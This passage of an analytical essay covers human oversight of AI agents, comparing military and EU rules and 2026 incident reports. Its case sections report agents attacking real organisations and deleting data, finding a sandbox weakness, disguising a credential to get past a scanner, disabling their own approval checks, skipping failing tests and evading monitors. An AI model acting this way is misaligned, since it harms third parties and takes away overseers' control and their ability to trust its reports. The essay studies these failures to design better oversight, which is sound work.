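Official rules differ widely in how much they rely on approval. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs autonomous weapons. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports a third rule, in force since September 2026, for software that Pentagon teams write with AI.

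| | Directive 3000.09 | AI Act, Article 14 | Pentagon software rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | High-risk AI systems, excluding purely military ones | Code that AI writes or changes |
| The human's part | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context | Review of all such code |
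| Must a person approve each action? | No | Not in general | Only changes that affect security or safety |
| Who is responsible | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care | Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and deployers must assign competent overseers | Developers and their teams remain fully accountable |

The directive is looser than the rule Miller described. Senior officials must approve most types of autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them, but nobody has to approve each shot. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that intercept sudden attacks on a staffed base, don't even need the senior review.

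The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The interface must also show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take.

"Appropriate" could mean that a person approves each shot from one weapon but only switches another on. The phrase dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping it without making it clearer. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, says in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 version was the first major update. Even the term "autonomous weapons" remains in dispute, so Tan (2026) calls for updated definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

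Pentagon officials describe a stricter practice than the directive requires. In June 2026 one said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would be a move from management by consent towards management by exception. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

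The directive may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

Article 14 focuses more on whether the overseer can do the job. She must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, watch for unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system. The article requires approval mainly for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

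These requirements answer part of Woods's objection, since they cover ability as well as the formal power to refuse. They are harder to apply to an agent that takes thousands of small actions. Baum and colleagues suggest that "unexpected performance" for such an agent should include patterns across many actions. They think nobody should deploy it in high-risk work until people can oversee it properly, though they leave open whether deploying it before then would break Article 14.

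The article is not yet binding. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force that month, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The Pentagon's software rule comes closest to the argument for requiring approval. It treats AI-written code as unverified, requires at least roughly the same review as for human-written code, and keeps developers fully accountable for the result. A developer who can read the code is much better able to judge it than the healthcare operator who built her practice's software without being able to read it. But if AI lets the developer's team write three times as much code, the team has three times as much to review. Unless managers allow for the extra review, the developer will be less able to judge each change but still fully accountable for it.

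### When the approver is responsible

An approver can fairly be open to blame for an action when five conditions hold:

- She knew that the decision was hers, and had enough time to make it.
- She had the information and expertise to tell a good proposal from a bad one.
- She could refuse, or ask for a change, without a penalty that made refusing unrealistic.
- Her answer settled the matter. The system would do what she approved and nothing more, and would not act if she refused or failed to answer.
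- She did not take the care that someone in her position reasonably should.

An organisation can give the person doing the check-in a duty just by assigning her the role, and she may then have to explain a decision that she was badly placed to make. "I had four seconds and couldn't see the cancellation" is a good explanation, and it gives investigators a reason to question whoever set the time limit and designed the screen. The excuse fails if she caused the problem herself, for example by muting the alerts.

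Most of these conditions are easy to check from the design of the system and the operator's instructions. The second is harder to check, because approvers may not know how good their own judgement is. Woods suggests measuring how well a person can tell correct machine output from incorrect, separately from how much evidence she needs before accepting or rejecting it.

Suppose two operators each receive 100 good proposals and 20 bad ones. Both approve 90 of the good ones, but the first approves 4 of the bad ones and the second approves 18. The second operator refuses 10% of each kind, so the proposals she approves are no more likely to be good than the ones she refuses. Her record would still show 12 refusals in 120 decisions, which could easily be mistaken for careful oversight. Her employer can detect the problem only by comparing her decisions with the right answers, for instance by slipping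 in some proposals it already knows are bad.

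## Subordinates that do not keep to their limits

A supervisor's approval controls what happens only if the subordinate does what she approved and nothing more. Every other limit in a window also depends on the subordinate keeping to it. For example, a drone that may take any route through the valley except over the farm must be able to locate the farm's boundary, detect when it is getting close, and turn away.

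### The rules nobody writes down

In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller explains why a supervisor can't state every limit. She would have to foresee every situation and every way the job could fail, which would amount to writing a program instead of delegating. She relies on unwritten rules for the rest, just as football rule books generally don't ban guns because everyone already understands that they aren't allowed.

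A subordinate can also use the backplane to decide what to do when the plan fails. A quarterback who can't throw his long pass may run with the ball instead, because he knows the team wants to gain ground.

Some machines already had a kind of backplane in 2014. In oil refineries and nuclear plants, engineers build fail-safe behaviours into the equipment and the control system, and these apply whatever the controller orders. Some drones fly to a set point if they lose the control signal. An engineer can look up these rules, but an AI agent gets most of its background rules from training, so nobody has a complete list of them. A user may discover that a rule is missing only when the agent does something the rule would have prevented.

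Miller also assumed that delegating to machines avoids one cause of distrust between strangers, which is that they don't know each other's intentions. He thought machines "(to date at least)" never tried to make a supervisor believe they were following instructions while they pursued something else. A supervisor who isn't deceived in this way can plan her attention around what she expects to hear. In his example, an anaesthetist who supervises several others reviews their plans at the start and hears periodic updates, and she relies on them to interrupt her when they depart significantly from the plan.

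Studies of AI agents contain examples of four failures: the supervisor never stated the limit, the agent misread it, the agent could not do the task within the limit and did not report this, and the agent understood the limit but crossed it.

### An email without a preview

In Pochampally and colleagues' study, the agent emailed a professor without asking for confirmation. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. The agent had followed that student's instruction exactly, but it broke a rule the student hadn't thought to state, that people like to see a message before it goes out in their name.

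In another task, the agent planned a schedule and also saved it as a file. Eight of the 20 students mentioned being surprised to find the file. Even computer science undergraduates at one university had slightly different expectations, so an agent could not have met all of them.

### A real company mistaken for a target

Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The testers also did not say which systems were in scope.

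Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and could be reached from the exercise network. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic later reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that it had misjudged its limits and would have kept to clearer ones. However, it almost never questioned its assumption, and Anthropic considers the attack reckless.

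An agent can also forget a limit that it understood at the start. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer.

### Tasks that don't fit inside the limits

Most of the kinds of instruction Miller distinguishes require a subordinate to report when it can't comply. AI agents sometimes appear to comply instead. One user in Mittal and colleagues' collection asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Another agent, which its owners judged by how quickly it resolved customers' problems, marked problems as resolved before the customers had confirmed it. Such cases made up only about 2% of the reported failures, but they are easy to miss because the visible result is a success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government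 research body, has seen similar behaviour. It reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its own summary.

Sometimes no permitted action will complete the task. Anthropic built several tests that recreated parts of the incidents, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The right response was to stop and say that the task was impossible as set. In this test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

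A subordinate also needs a way to say that it can't do a task. In one of the four real incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of that incident, so it isn't clear how much difference a working exit would have made. But providing one takes little effort, and a supervisor who wants to hear "I can't do this" should make sure the agent can end the job by saying it.

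### Limits the agent understood

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's trial of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which said to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

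The model was working in a sandbox that blocked outside access, and it spent an hour finding a weakness there so that it could post. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. This suggests that the model did not simply misread the two conflicting instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

In another case, the same model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential it was using. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so it had plainly understood the barrier. A subordinate can therefore be honest about its limits without obeying them, and Miller's assumption covers only the honesty.

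Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify. During its incident, it published a malicious package in a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value, but it has since concluded that they were not enough to support such strong claims about what the model believed.

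The change of mind came from rerunning the incident with altered evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of the original evidence, without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. A model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue would probably misread more clearly worded limits too, so rewording them might not help much.

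### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that other people rely on) against targets outside the scope of the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

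AISI then explicitly told Astra that it could target only listed local systems. The model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, it defended itself by claiming that the attack was harmless or that nobody had prohibited it. Under the second defence, anything not prohibited is permitted, which is the opposite of how a backplane works.

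Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The software let Astra carry on without an answer from a person. If it had held the attack until someone answered, the request would have been a real check-in.

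OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is more favourable, finding that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on the company's own coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra removed the check-ins itself by enabling every available action and switching off approval for each one, then scheduled an automation.

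The two results can both be right. OpenAI's tasks came from everyday work, in which an agent rarely has much reason to leave its scope, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular failure. AISI's percentages also count completed attacks, so a more capable model will have a higher percentage than a less capable one that attempts attacks equally often. Skill may not explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. AISI also cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

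OpenAI's figure is the better guide for a supervisor of routine coding. AISI's figure is a reason for caution in jobs where the agent meets an obstacle and has the skill and tools to get around it.

OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico attributes this to concern that existing safeguards would not be enough for future models, though that explanation is second-hand. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on open release with stricter safeguards on high-risk security work.

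### Instructions and barriers

A limit that the supervisor gives as an instruction holds only if the subordinate reads, remembers and follows it. She can remove that dependence by enforcing the limit with permissions in the systems around the subordinate. For example, if the bank caps the assistant's card at $5,000, it will decline charges beyond that amount even if the assistant attempts them.

In July 2026, agents that AISI had given access to the open internet, with some safety filters off, took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The programmer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising because AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. IT Brief UK reports that AISI is now reviewing its tests so that containment holds even if a model probes its limits.

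In August, OpenAI also announced isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools for its more capable models. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar separation for communications networks, in which an AI model may propose a change but separate systems verify it, authorise it and carry it out.

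Barriers can fail, however, if they are set up incorrectly. Anthropic's testers mistakenly believed they had cut off the internet. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that in a later AISI test, a configuration error put two Astra models further inside a simulated network than the researchers had intended. This time the internet was off, and that second barrier limited the damage the error could do. A persistent agent may also find a weakness in a carefully set up barrier, as OpenAI's did after an hour.

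An instruction is quick to write, but the supervisor then has to keep checking that the agent follows it. Mittal and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had to "babysit" most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the job alone. A barrier takes longer to set up and sometimes blocks legitimate work, but the agent then needs less watching.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction takes one minute to write and the supervisor spends three minutes after each job checking that the agent kept to it. A barrier takes an hour to set up and test. It wrongly blocks one job in 20, and each wrong block takes ten minutes to sort out, an average of half a minute per job. For *n* jobs, the instruction takes 1 + 3*n* minutes and the barrier takes 60 + 0.5*n*, so the barrier takes less total time from the 24th job onward. For a single job, the instruction is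 much faster, which helps explain why people rely on instructions even when they know a barrier is more reliable. If the limit protects something irreplaceable, the supervisor may want the barrier even for one job.

Permission rules can't enforce every limit on an agent. They can stop it from sending email, but they can't easily stop it from sending a tactless message. For limits of that kind, the person delegating can enforce a check-in by having the software hold each message until they have read it.

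### What the agent's own report is worth

Many check-ins depend on the subordinate to tell the supervisor what it did, or to notice that it should ask. The four failures affect these differently:

| Failure | Example | What the agent's own report may tell her | A better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never stated the limit | The email to the professor | The truth, but after the email has gone | A preview before sending |
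| The agent misread it | The attack on the real company | That it stayed in scope, which is false | A list of authorised targets that separate software checks |
| It could not comply and did not report this | The skipped software tests | That the tests no longer fail | The tests themselves |
| It understood the limit and crossed it | The disguised credential | Everything or nothing, depending on its honesty | A record that the agent cannot alter |

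An agent can mislead its supervisor without lying. If it misreads a limit, it can break that limit and sincerely report that it complied. Asking or training it to be honest would not correct that report.

The value of a clean report depends on how often the agent reports its own failures. Suppose an agent crosses a limit in 2% of jobs and reports 90% of these crossings. The chance that a job with no reported problem contains a crossing then falls to 0.2%. If another agent crosses limits just as often but reports only 10% of the crossings, the chance is still 1.8%, so the supervisor learns almost nothing from a clean report. The second agent would also seem more reliable at first, because it would report fewer problems.

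The 2026 evidence on Miller's assumption about honesty is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence, and no goals beyond the assigned task. Astra invented false identities in AISI's tests, but it used them to deceive software developers, not its supervisor. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is the finding that fits Miller's assumption least. There was also weak evidence from the model's internal activity that it sometimes expressed more confidence than it had.

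A model's reasoning gives the supervisor more information than its final report, but the model produces both. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. The monitors that review the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated. Separate classifiers that block dangerous activity would have stopped all three incidents. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra can also sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to, though OpenAI has not found that it generally evades them unprompted.

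Checking individual actions has a different weakness, since each step may look acceptable when the sequence does not. To address this, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole job and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. Its alerts and pauses also take some of the user's attention. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since had to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

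A barrier can also prompt a check-in, because blocking an action leaves a record that does not depend on the agent's account. A single blocked attempt may be a harmless mistake, but an hour of attempts on the same barrier is a reason for the supervisor to investigate. A rule that pauses the job after several blocked attempts would bring the supervisor in before the agent found a way through.

### People overstep too

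Human subordinates also exceed their authority, hide mistakes and misread instructions, and organisations still delegate to them. This suggests that delegation does not require perfect obedience. In economic models of delegation, the supervisor should often leave the subordinate some choice even though the two want different things.

But organisations don't rely on instructions alone when they delegate to people. They also set spending caps, require second signatures and bring in auditors. Employees know that they may lose their jobs or reputations, and it is doubtful that an AI agent responds to those risks in the same way. The human precedent therefore supports delegating to agents under similar controls, but it offers much less support for giving an agent wide access and only a written request to be careful.

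Copies of a model also tend to fail together. If one assistant in an office of 50 misunderstands the expenses policy, the others may well get it right and one of them may point out the mistake, but 50 copies of an AI agent may all misunderstand it in the same way. In the Opus 4.7 incident, Anthropic ran the same exercise four times, and the model attacked the same real company each time. A second copy would have been a poor check on the first.

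In other respects, AI agents are easier to supervise than people. Anthropic tested whether its models had misread their limits by replaying the incidents with one fact changed to see whether the models would do the same thing again. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar incidents. An employer could do neither with human staff. Even so, Anthropic's first, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents, and its tests before release had not shown that any of its models would behave this badly.
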